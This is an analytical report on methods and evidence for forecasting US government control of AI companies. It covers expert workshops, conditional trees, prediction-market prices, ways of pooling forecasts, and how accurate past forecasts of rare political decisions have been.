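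The forms also show that quoting 34 percent as the chance of nationalization would be misleading. Under the contractor form, one company makes a voluntary deal and its competitors may carry on as before. Only the last two forms, with 7 percent between them, require the government to take over or compel any company. Even the 4 percent for nationalization excludes some takeovers. If the government took over a company before the project began, the project would count as a government lab. If the government waited until it had seen the finished system, as two participants expected, the takeover would not count at all.

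Participants also forecast who would control a government-led project, giving a 46 percent chance that it would be the military or the intelligence agencies rather than a civilian department. Several at first overlooked the condition that the project was government-led, so their early answers were invalid. Because experts misread this question even with the organizers there to explain it, a survey about response probabilities should include a check that respondents have noticed the condition.

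### Why discussion changed so little

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing one another's answers, but it doesn't require them to reach a consensus. After training in forecasting, the participants wrote their estimates and reasons. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, along with the 35-innovation dataset, and could revise their numbers. After a discussion, each person made a final forecast, and the organizers averaged these.

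Eight of the 11 forecasters said the historical data had led them to raise their overall forecast, but most changes were small. Those who started high mostly finished high, and the initial forecasts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the final ones (R² = 0.9). This doesn't by itself show that people hardly moved, because R² would have been 1 if everyone had added ten points. The forecasters also became no more certain, as their average interval was 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end.

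The participants probably disagreed about things no one could settle in an afternoon, such as how a future president would see AI. If they had disagreed because some of them lacked important facts, sharing those facts should have brought them closer together. They may also have been reluctant to abandon numbers they had already written down. More time might not have helped much, since the views of experts and superforecasters didn't converge much either in the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, which ran from June to October with 169 forecasters.

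The 34 percent is therefore an average of views that remained far apart, so anyone who quotes it should also give the 28 and 40 percent. Discussion helped clear up misunderstandings, but it is a poor way to find out which participants are right.

### Conditional trees and the value of information

Five participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military rival developed very advanced AI. Participants weren't asked how much more likely, so the workshop's results don't give a response probability for trigger A, a rival's breakthrough. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method for eliciting such estimates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

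The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance of extinction, then named earlier events that would considerably change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, either on its own or if another event in the tree had already happened. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened and if it didn't.

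These answers give each question a value of information, which measures how much learning the answer would change the forecast on average. A question scores well only if its event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. This result comes from only eight people making quick judgments, and nobody will know for years whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

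The same approach can rank the triggers for state control. A simple version multiplies the size of each possible change in the forecast, up or down, by the probability of that change. The forecast in the illustrative trigger table starts at 15.7 percent.

| Trigger (illustrative figures) | Chance that it happens | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
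| C: war | 8% | 43.6% | 13.2% | 4.5 points |
| B: attack or accident | 40% | 19.9% | 12.9% | 3.3 points |

A war would raise the forecast by 27.93 points, and its absence would lower it by 2.43, so the average change is

0.08 × 27.93 + 0.92 × 2.43 = 4.5 points

For an attack or accident, the same calculation is 0.40 × 4.18 + 0.60 × 2.79, or 3.3 points. War ranks higher, although the disaster path is more likely (3.2 percent against 2.8). Squaring the changes, which gives extra weight to large ones, would make war's score almost six times as high. McCaslin and colleagues use their own standardized score, which could rank close cases differently.

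The rule that an event must be at least 10 percent likely would have excluded war from this comparison, even though war is the more informative of the two triggers. The rule keeps experts from spending time on far-fetched events, but a lower minimum would work better for rare political decisions.

The calculation uses conditional forecasts instead of response probabilities because an event can be informative without causing anything, as when the outbreak of war is a sign of high tension with China. A tree can also include events that aren't triggers. Whether Congress renews the Defense Production Act before December 11 would be a useful question, partly because it will be answered soon.

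The answers can also be checked for mistakes, because the two conditional forecasts, each weighted by the chance of its condition, must add up to the original forecast. For war, 0.08 × 43.6 + 0.92 × 13.25 = 15.7. If a forecaster's numbers don't add up this way, at least one of them is wrong.

### The panel's forecast of restrictions on releases

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, which includes superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included a question about when American, British or European Union authorities would restrict the "initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds", as the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes it.

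The median expert gave this a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030. The summary reports separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress on several other questions, but not on this one.

Panelists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to European Union powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold models back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

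On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't count because the panel's question was about initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. This fits the argument that governments tend to step in after publication. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is closer to the panel's question, but a request that a company accepts may not count as a restriction. The request was also based on national security concerns, according to The Standard's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, and these may not count as safety concerns. The institute said it would watch whether the actions around GPT-5.6 met its criteria.

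If GPT-5.6 did count, the panel's forecast would look much too slow. At a constant hazard rate, a 25 percent chance by 2028 is between 1 and 2 percent a month, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. An event within the first month would have been quite a surprise. If GPT-5.6 didn't count, the forecast could still be right, although the government had twice within a month limited who could use a leading model. A forecaster who wants to know how ready governments are to intervene should therefore look at the two near misses and the official answer.

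A restriction on one release isn't state control, but the panel's forecast can help to check an estimate of state control. If the government would nearly always restrict a release before taking control, a 50 percent chance of a restriction and a 15.7 percent chance of state control imply that almost one in three restrictions would lead to state control. The true share would have to be higher, because the panel's 50 percent includes British and European restrictions, while the illustrative table's 15.7 percent covers only the United States. Anyone who finds one in three implausible would need to lower the estimate of state control or explain how the government could gain control without restricting a release.

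The same survey provides a figure for trigger B. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would occur by the end of 2050. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. For experts, this implies roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035, so the illustrative 40 percent by the end of 2029 looks too high for an event this serious.

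Lowering the trigger probability from 40 to 15 percent would reduce the combined probability from 15.7 to 13.9 percent. But the response probability should then rise above 8 percent, because the government would be more likely to react strongly to a disaster of that size. If it rises to 20 percent, the combined probability is 15.5 percent, almost the same as before. Forecasters who define "serious" differently may therefore agree on the combined probability while disagreeing about both the trigger and response probabilities.

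Some expert surveys mention state control without forecasting it. For one question in its 2026 survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations asked respondents to suppose that a leading AI lab "is nationalized or brought under direct state control" within three years and to rate the effects. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 60 percent expected this to leave advanced AI in fewer hands. Because the question assumed a takeover, that figure is not an estimate of how likely one is.

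### How to pool several forecasts

The workshop averaged its participants' answers, while the panel reports medians. A median is not affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it helps when a few people may have misread a question, but with only two forecasters it equals the mean. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, also used medians in an earlier workshop with the Future of Life Institute, where only five or six people answered each question on average.

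Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of state control at 2 percent and another at 40. The arithmetic mean is 21 percent. Another method averages the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, and 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(0.0204 × 0.667) = 0.117

Converting this back into a probability gives 0.117/1.117, or about 10 percent. The choice of method therefore halves the estimate, even though both forecasts stay the same.

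The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two forecasters is basically right and nobody knows which. It also has the advantage that if each participant's probabilities for the five forms add up to that person's total, the average probabilities add up to the average total. The geometric mean of odds doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first forecaster's 2 percent consists of 1 percent for a consortium and 1 percent for a contractor, while the second's 40 percent consists of 30 and 10. Pooling the odds for each form gives 6.2 and 3.2 percent, which add up to 9.4, but pooling the odds for the totals gives 10.4.

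The geometric mean of the odds better reflects news that changes every forecaster's odds by the same factor. If a new law doubles both forecasters' odds of state control, the pooled odds also double, and the pooled probability rises from about 10 to 19 percent. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 21 to 30.5 percent, which multiplies the odds by only 1.65 even though each forecaster's odds doubled.

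The geometric mean is also much more sensitive to very low answers than the arithmetic mean. If the first forecaster said 0.1 percent instead of 2, the geometric mean would fall from about 10 to 2.5 percent, and the arithmetic mean only from 21 to 20. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others said. People often choose between 0.1 and 2 percent rather casually, so the geometric mean is risky unless the forecasters have thought hard about small probabilities.

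The choice of averaging method doesn't matter much when forecasts are close together. For the workshop's two group averages, 28 and 40 percent, both methods give about 34. The organizers also tried three more complex ways of pooling the individual answers and found no dramatic differences. When two methods give very different results, readers need to see the individual forecasts, because the disagreement among forecasters matters more than either average.

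### Whether to combine or pool first

A group forecasting a list of triggers can reach a total in two ways. Each forecaster can combine their own numbers into a total, and the group then pools those totals. Or the group can pool the answers to each question first and then combine the pooled answers. The two totals can differ considerably, even if the group uses the arithmetic mean whenever it pools.

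Suppose two forecasters estimate the path from a war to state control:

| Illustrative figures | Trigger probability | Response probability | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Second forecaster | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Average of each column | 35% | 35% | 6% |

Both put the path probability at 6 percent. But multiplying the averages in the first two columns gives 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25 percent, about twice either estimate. They probably have different wars in mind. The first may be thinking of a major war with China, which is unlikely but would put great pressure on AI companies. The second may be thinking of any military operation abroad.

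The error can also go the other way. If one forecaster gave 10 percent for both numbers and the other gave 60 percent for both, their path probabilities would be 1 and 36 percent, which average 18.5 percent. Pooling each column first would again give 12.25 percent, which is too low. In general, pooling first overestimates the path probability when the forecasters who think a trigger is likely expect a weak response, and underestimates it when they expect a strong one.

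The group can publish a table with both columns by dividing the average path probability by the average trigger probability to get a pooled response probability. For the two forecasters in the table, this gives 6/35, or 17 percent. The result is closer to the second forecaster's 10 percent than to the first's 60 percent because the second thinks a war is six times as likely and so contributes most of the group's average probability of war.

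Averaging the forecasts for each path before combining the paths also distorts the total. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six independent paths a 10 percent chance and another gives each a 1 percent chance. The chance that at least one path occurs is 46.9 percent for the first forecaster and 5.9 percent for the second, which average 26.4 percent. Averaging each path first gives 5.5 percent per path and a total of 28.8 percent. This total is higher because it ignores uncertainty about which forecaster is right. That uncertainty acts like a common cause, as in the example of tension with China, because all six paths are more likely if the first forecaster is right.

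So it is usually better to combine each forecaster's estimates across triggers before averaging across forecasters. The exception is a group of specialists who each know only part of the subject. A scholar of the Chinese military may have a well-founded estimate for war but only a vague idea of whether OpenAI could go bankrupt. Averaging that scholar's total with a financial analyst's would give their guesses as much weight as their informed estimates. In such a group, the estimates in each row can come from the specialists who know that trigger best, provided that the same people estimate both the trigger and the response, or that everyone first agrees in writing on what the trigger means.

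## What prediction markets and forecasting platforms say

Workshops and panels collect forecasts on set dates, while online platforms update theirs whenever somebody changes a forecast or places a bet. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities without staking money. On the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, they trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents suggests traders put the chance at roughly 40 percent. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. The platforms' figures for a US takeover of an AI company range from about 20 to almost 80 percent, mostly because the questions differ.

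### What each platform would count

By November 2025, 82 people had forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), and their combined estimate of the chance of a takeover before 2029 was 20 percent. By June 2026, there were 111 forecasters and the estimate was 23 percent.

Kalshi's version, which has a later deadline, pays out if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*. The price was 37 cents on March 18, 2026. Octagon AI, which analyzes prediction markets, recorded 40 cents in June.

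This rule leaves "operational control" undefined. Someone could argue that the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 met it, because officials decided for 19 days who could use Anthropic's main product. Traders therefore have to guess both what the government will do and how the exchange would settle an unclear case. Suppose they see a 25 percent chance of an obvious takeover, a 30 percent chance of only a disputed one, and a 50 percent chance that the exchange would count the disputed one. The contract is then worth 25 + 15 = 40 cents, 15 cents more than if only an obvious takeover counted.

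Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* has more explicit rules. Government authority over the company or its main models must be "dominant". The market resolves yes if federal officials hold most of the board seats, consistently steer the chief executive's major decisions, or force the company to shut down. It also resolves yes if an agency copies OpenAI's models, but that would not be state control, because OpenAI would still decide what to train and release. In February 2026 the price was 21 percent for a takeover before 2030, with 88 traders.

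The highest figures are for soft nationalization. On Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), three forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that it would happen to at least one leading AI company. On Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, nine traders gave 78 percent. The Manifold figure is for a different event from state control of AI development, and probably a much more likely one. Under Manifold's rules, a company qualifies if the government has at least two of three kinds of control (over management, operations and finances), and one measure is enough for each kind. A company would therefore qualify if it had permanent government liaisons with broad oversight powers and was subject to unusually strict federal cybersecurity rules, even if it still chose what to train and release. A federal license for every large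 training run could amount to state control, but it would not qualify by itself because it is only one kind of control.

Manifold also had a price of 47 percent for "hard nationalization", which requires majority government ownership or comprehensive control, such as making all staff federal employees. Since every hard nationalization also counts as a soft one, the two prices imply about a 60 percent chance (47 out of 78) that a soft nationalization would also be a hard one.

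### Putting the figures on a yearly scale

A forecast for the end of 2029 should be higher than one for the end of 2028, because it covers an extra year. Turning the earlier formula for hazard rates around removes most of that difference:

hazard rate = −ln(1 − P) / T

Here P is the probability, T is the number of years left and ln is the natural logarithm. For Kalshi in mid-June 2026, the formula gives −ln(0.60) / 3.54 = 0.144, or about 14 percent a year. The next table includes two smaller Manifold questions, *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* and *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*. The second covers government "ownership or control".

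| Question | Date of figure | Participation | Deadline | Probability | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: any US AI company or project | November 2025 | 82 forecasters | End of 2028 | 20% | 7% |
| Metaculus: the same question | June 2026 | 111 forecasters | End of 2028 | 23% | 10% |
| Kalshi: any private AI company or project | March 2026 | Not given | End of 2029 | 37% | 12% |
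| Kalshi: the same question | June 2026 | 419 contracts | End of 2029 | 40% | 14% |
| Manifold: OpenAI | February 2026 | 88 traders | End of 2029 | 21% | 6% |
| Manifold: Anthropic | September 2025 | 14 traders | End of 2029 | 23% | 6% |
| Manifold: any major AI lab | September 2025 | 9 traders | End of 2028 | 23% | 8% |

Metaculus's implied annual rate rose from 7 percent in November 2025 to 10 percent in June 2026, when Kalshi's was 14 percent. Comparing Kalshi's June rate with Metaculus's November rate therefore overstates the gap between the platforms. Extending Metaculus's newer rate to the end of 2029 gives a 31 percent chance of a takeover. Of the 20 points between Metaculus's original 20 percent and Kalshi's 40 percent, the newer forecast accounts for about 3 and the extra year for about 8, while neither explains the other 9.

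Different definitions probably don't explain the 9-point gap, because the two headline questions are almost the same. Kalshi's term, "operational control", also sounds slightly harder to achieve than "control", which should make Kalshi's figure lower.

The hazard might not be constant, though. Unlike Metaculus's question, Kalshi's covers the first year of the next president's term. If the chance of a takeover is 23 percent by the end of 2028 and 40 percent by the end of 2029, then the chance for 2029 alone, given no earlier takeover, is (0.40 − 0.23) / 0.77, or 22 percent. Traders who expect the next president to be twice as likely to intervene could therefore agree with both figures.

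A probability can also be low mostly because the deadline is early. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) was a 1.9 percent chance that the US would restrict foreign access to generative AI services before 2026. The government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models less than six months after that deadline.

### Little money and a long wait

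Kalshi's June figure came from 419 contracts. At 40 cents each, they would have cost about $170, so one person with a modest budget could have moved the price. The price fell by 9 points on April 16 and rose by 9 on April 18, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. The unexplained gap between Kalshi and Metaculus is also about 9 points.

The distant deadline also discourages people from correcting a wrong price. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a takeover by the end of 2029 is 31 percent. For that trader, a contract that pays $1 if there is no takeover has an expected payout of 69 cents, but the money arrives after three and a half years. If the same money could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the contract is worth 0.69 / 1.04^3.54, or 60 cents, today. It cost 62 cents in June, so the trader wouldn't buy it. By the same calculation, a contract that pays $1 if there is a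 takeover is worth 27 cents. The trader has no reason to bet while the takeover price is between 27 and 40 cents, so Kalshi's price could stay 9 points too high even if every trader knew it. Interest on money held in open bets would narrow that range.

There may be no easy way to attract more trading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who names three groups willing to lose money to well-informed traders: naive bettors, people who subsidize a market because they want the information, and people who use it as insurance. Subsidies are scarce because one person pays and everybody learns the answer. Someone repeatedly subsidized Manifold's nationalization market, but it still had only nine traders. Insurance might work better, since investors in AI companies could offset their losses from a takeover by betting that one will happen. But people pay extra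 for insurance, so their bets would tend to push the price above the true probability.

### The market on a government stake in Anthropic

The best record of how traders reacted to an actual intervention comes from a narrower question, whether the US government would take a stake in Anthropic by the end of 2026. According to Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in Anthropic PBC?*, Polymarket's rules count any amount of equity or a binding agreement to acquire it. A tiny shareholding with no influence would be enough, so these prices don't belong in a table of paths to state control.

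| Date in 2026 | Kalshi | Polymarket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 18 | | 26% | |
| Later in May | 13% | 18% | 16% |
| May 28 | 12% | 40% | 26% |
| June 13, the day after the export-control order | | 36% | |
| A few days later | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| July 14 | | 20% | |

The May figures hardly count as forecasts. By May 18, traders had exchanged only $899 in total on Polymarket's contract, and its price had moved by 20 points or more within an hour several times that week. The best offers to buy and sell were 28 cents apart. Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* reported a fall from 26 to 16 percent over three days. On May 28 the average was back at 26 percent, but Francia (2026), in *Anthropic Drops to 26% for US Equity Stake Despite Deep Federal Ties*, noted that Kalshi's price was 12 percent and Polymarket's was 40, and wondered whether the two markets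 were pricing the same event.

On June 5 President Trump confirmed that officials were discussing ways to give the public "pieces" of AI companies, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% on Bipartisan Push for US Ownership* reported that the market probability of the government taking a stake in OpenAI, which was at the center of the talks, rose from 50 to 64 percent within three days. The Monexus' *Anthropic sits at the centre of a Washington bet on frontier AI* (2026) put the probability for Anthropic at 36 percent on June 13, the day after the Commerce Department's order. Within days, Prediction Hunt's *Anthropic Equity Stake Odds Drop to 23%* reported a 13-point fall. The approaching deadline can't explain this fall, because at a constant hazard rate three days would have lowered the probability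 by less than half a point.

Market prices for a US government stake in Anthropic or OpenAI stayed low. In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government and Anthropic had held no talks about a stake, and a Financial Times report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent. On July 14, Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* put the chance at 20 percent for Anthropic and only 16 percent for OpenAI, with about $1,000 traded on each. In late October, Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* still described the public-ownership ideas as proposals.

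### Why a stake can become less likely as control grows

Prediction Hunt argues that the June order made government ownership look redundant, because the order cost the government nothing, while a 5 percent stake would have cost about $48 billion.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 50 percent chance that officials want lasting influence over Anthropic and, if they do, a 70 percent chance that they would seek it through shares. The chance of a stake is then 35 percent. The order shows that officials are keener to intervene and have an easier method. If the chance that they want influence rises to 70 percent, but the chance that they would use shares falls to 30 percent, the chance of a stake drops to 21 percent. That is close to the fall in the market, even though government influence has become more likely.

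This argument is plausible, but the prices are weak evidence for it. The cost may not matter much, because OpenAI would donate its shares under the plan Deutscher describes. The price of a stake in Anthropic may also have fallen because traders learned that the talks didn't include the company. FutureSearch made that point in June and put the probability at 20 percent. Prediction Hunt's articles attributed the first fall in May to Anthropic's close cooperation with the government, the second to the government's hostility to Anthropic, and the third to coercion. One can find an explanation for any fall, and a 13-point fall is smaller than some of the hourly swings in May.

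Company valuations also indicate what traders expect, since private owners would probably lose money in a government takeover. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, a contract tracking the company's expected value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion. Astral Codex Ten reports that it recovered within a day or two. Traders apparently did not see the Pentagon's action as a step toward a takeover.

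### Getting response probabilities from conditional markets

None of these prices shows which trigger would lead to a takeover, but a conditional market could help. Traders bet on whether state control will occur if a certain trigger happens, and the exchange refunds every bet if the trigger doesn't happen. The price is therefore a conditional forecast, which can be converted into a response probability with the earlier formula.

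Suppose the price of state control is 28 percent if a rival country makes a breakthrough and 12 percent if none does. The response probability is

(0.28 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 18%

Dividing the prices of two ordinary contracts would give the same conditional forecast. If a contract on a breakthrough costs 25 cents, and one that pays only if both a breakthrough and state control happen costs 7 cents, the forecast chance of state control given a breakthrough is 7/25, or 28 percent. But in thin markets this division magnifies small pricing errors. If the first price could be anywhere from 22 to 28 cents and the second from 5 to 9, the forecast could range from 18 to 41 percent.

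Refunds also discourage trading on rare triggers. Suppose a contract on state control given a war is underpriced by 10 cents. If the chance of war is 8 percent, the exchange will probably refund the bet, and a trader's expected profit is only 0.8 cents. Few people would tie up money for years to earn that, so trading would be thinnest on the triggers that historical records cover worst.

Metaculus has asked conditional questions with no money at stake. Twelve forecasters estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and when if it didn't. Their estimates were July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without one. No restriction came, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and its accuracy can't be checked.

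### Why conditional prices don't measure causes

Even a busy conditional market shows only that two events tend to go together. Suppose tension with China has a 30 percent chance of being high, and that a company's refusal of a defense demand has no effect whatever on state control:

| Condition (illustrative figures) | Chance of a refusal | Chance of state control, with or without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
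| High tension (30%) | 60% | 40% |
| Calm (70%) | 20% | 5% |

Refusals happen mostly in tense periods, when state control is also more likely. Well-informed traders would therefore price state control at 25 percent if a company refuses and 11 percent if none does. The formula would turn these prices into a response probability of about 15 percent, although the true one is zero. The prices would still be correct, because a refusal is a sign that state control has become more likely.

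Separate markets for tense and calm periods would reveal the error, since the price would be 40 percent in the tense periods and 5 percent in the calm ones whether or not a company refused. But the exchange would need a public test of what counts as high tension, and each added condition would divide the same few traders among more markets. If a trigger happened at random, the difference in price would measure its effect directly. Wars don't start at random, so a forecaster still needs separate evidence about causes, such as the reasons officials gave for past takeovers.

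### Making the total agree with its parts

When related questions trade separately, their prices can be inconsistent. Manifold's 47 percent for hard nationalization before 2030 is higher than Kalshi's 40 percent for operational control by the same deadline, yet a hard nationalization would almost certainly involve operational control. If both exchanges used real money, traders could profit by buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one until the inconsistency disappeared. They can't do that here because Manifold uses play money.

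Manifold's own prices for hard nationalization are at least possible:

| Company | Chance of hard nationalization |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21% |
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 19% |
| xAI | 30% |
| Any other leading AI company | 39% |
| At least one of these | 47% |

The total can't be lower than the largest row, 39 percent, and it would be about 80 percent if the five rows were independent. A total of 47 percent therefore implies that nationalizations would mostly happen together. The rows add up to 1.34 expected nationalizations, counting the "other" row as one company. Dividing by 0.47 gives an average of almost three companies nationalized if any are. That makes sense if the government would act against the whole industry, although the nine traders may not have worked this out.

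The economist Robin Hanson designed combinatorial markets to keep such prices consistent automatically. The five triggers and state control make six yes-or-no questions, with 64 possible combinations of answers. An automated trader, the market maker, keeps a probability for each combination. It prices any bet by adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which the bet would win, so the prices of related bets always agree.

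Suppose the market starts with the illustrative forecasts from the trigger table, which put the chance of war at 8 percent and the chance of state control at 43.6 percent with a war and 13.25 percent without one. A trader who knows a lot about wartime policy then buys contracts on state control given a war until their price reaches 60 percent. The market maker leaves the chance of war at 8 percent and raises the overall chance of state control from 15.7 to 17.0 percent. With separate markets, somebody else would have to notice the change and correct the overall chance. The new figure could still be wrong, since the calculation guarantees only that the prices are consistent with one another.

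The market maker also solves part of the problem of thin trading, because it will always accept a bet. Somebody has to cover its losses, but in Hanson's design they have a limit. If all combinations start out equally likely, the most it can lose is

b × ln(number of combinations)

where a larger b means that it takes more money to move a price. With b at $100, the limit is $69 for one yes-or-no question and $416 for all six. That is a small price for a complete set of conditional forecasts, though a market this small would attract few experts. Adding questions soon makes the calculation impractical, because each one doubles the number of combinations, and thirty questions have more than a billion.

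## How accurate forecasts of rare political decisions have been

Prices can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so forecasters need to know how accurate each method has been. Nobody has a track record of forecasting government takeovers of AI companies. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of elections, wars, new borders and nuclear tests, and much of it concerns events that were fairly common or only months away.

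### Why a good score can mean little

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

When events are rare, a forecaster can get an excellent score without knowing anything about individual cases. If 5 percent of events happen, always saying 5 percent earns an average of

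0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

Always forecasting zero scores 0.05, which is almost as good. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, therefore compares their scores with that of a forecast that always gives the average frequency. A method's score is evidence of skill only if it beats that benchmark.

### Political experts and the Good Judgment Project

Between 1984 and 2003, Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 predictions from 284 experts for the study behind *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Each question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, an example Collins gives in *Expert Political judgment*. The study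 therefore tested whether experts could predict if a situation would change, but the changes were mostly of a familiar kind.

A state takeover of AI development would be a policy change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts had trouble beating base rates when forecasting policy changes, and that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. This is a reason to start from historical frequencies, although for AI the choice of reference class can change the frequency by tens of percentage points.

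Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that 86 percent of the time, the project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. They were also up to 60 percent more accurate than the simple average of a control group's forecasts.

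Much of the superforecasters' accuracy came from skill. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters, the top 2 percent each year, kept that status the following year. An hour of training also improved accuracy in all four years of the project. Of the principles it taught, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link with accuracy.

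But the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent, and most concerned events less than a year away. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about anyone's ability to recognize a 5 percent chance over three years.

The project's most successful way of pooling forecasts could even make the forecast worse on such a question. The project took a geometric average of the odds and then usually pushed the result away from 50 percent, because people who each know something different should be more confident together than any of them is alone. In the earlier example of two forecasters who say 2 and 40 percent, the pooled odds are 0.117, or a probability of about 10 percent. Squaring the odds, one way to make a forecast more extreme, lowers the probability to 1.3 percent. The tournament's data can't show whether such a large adjustment would be right for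 a rare takeover.

### Long-range forecasts of nuclear tests and new borders

Nuclear tests are a closer match, because a government decides to carry one out and few ever do. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a total of 47 forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after 2022:

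| Average Brier score | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always giving the actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always saying "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
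| How often change happened | 2% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 13% | 23% |

Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists clearly beat both benchmarks, including one that used frequencies nobody could have known in advance. This is some of the best evidence that people can foresee rare government decisions. But over five years, always predicting "no change" did just as well. The five-year column is the closest in length to a forecast for the end of 2029, but it contains only one change, Pakistan's 1998 tests. The specialists did impressively on that one event, giving Pakistan an average of 58 percent and the countries that didn't test an average of 3 percent.

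Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Both groups also underestimated the chance of change over five years, with forecasts averaging 3 or 4 percentage points below the true rate of 10 percent. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had better-established principles to rely on, such as what building a bomb requires. Nobody has comparable principles for predicting when the US government will take over an industry.

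*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a discussion of the same data, suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually gifted. It also measures how well people ranked the cases. Given one country that tested a bomb within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists had about a 97 percent chance of giving the first a higher probability, and other forecasters had an 89 percent chance. But a forecaster who doubled every probability would produce the same ranking, so an expert could be good at saying which trigger is most dangerous and still be far off on the total probability.

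The study can't show whether people can tell 2 percent from 6, because participants had to choose from 0, 10, 20 percent and so on, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. Every path in the illustrative trigger table falls between 2 and 6 percent. Participants who gave 10 percent or more for the first five years also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. At a constant hazard rate, 10 percent over five years becomes 41 percent over 25. It is safer to estimate a yearly rate and use it to calculate the probability for each period.

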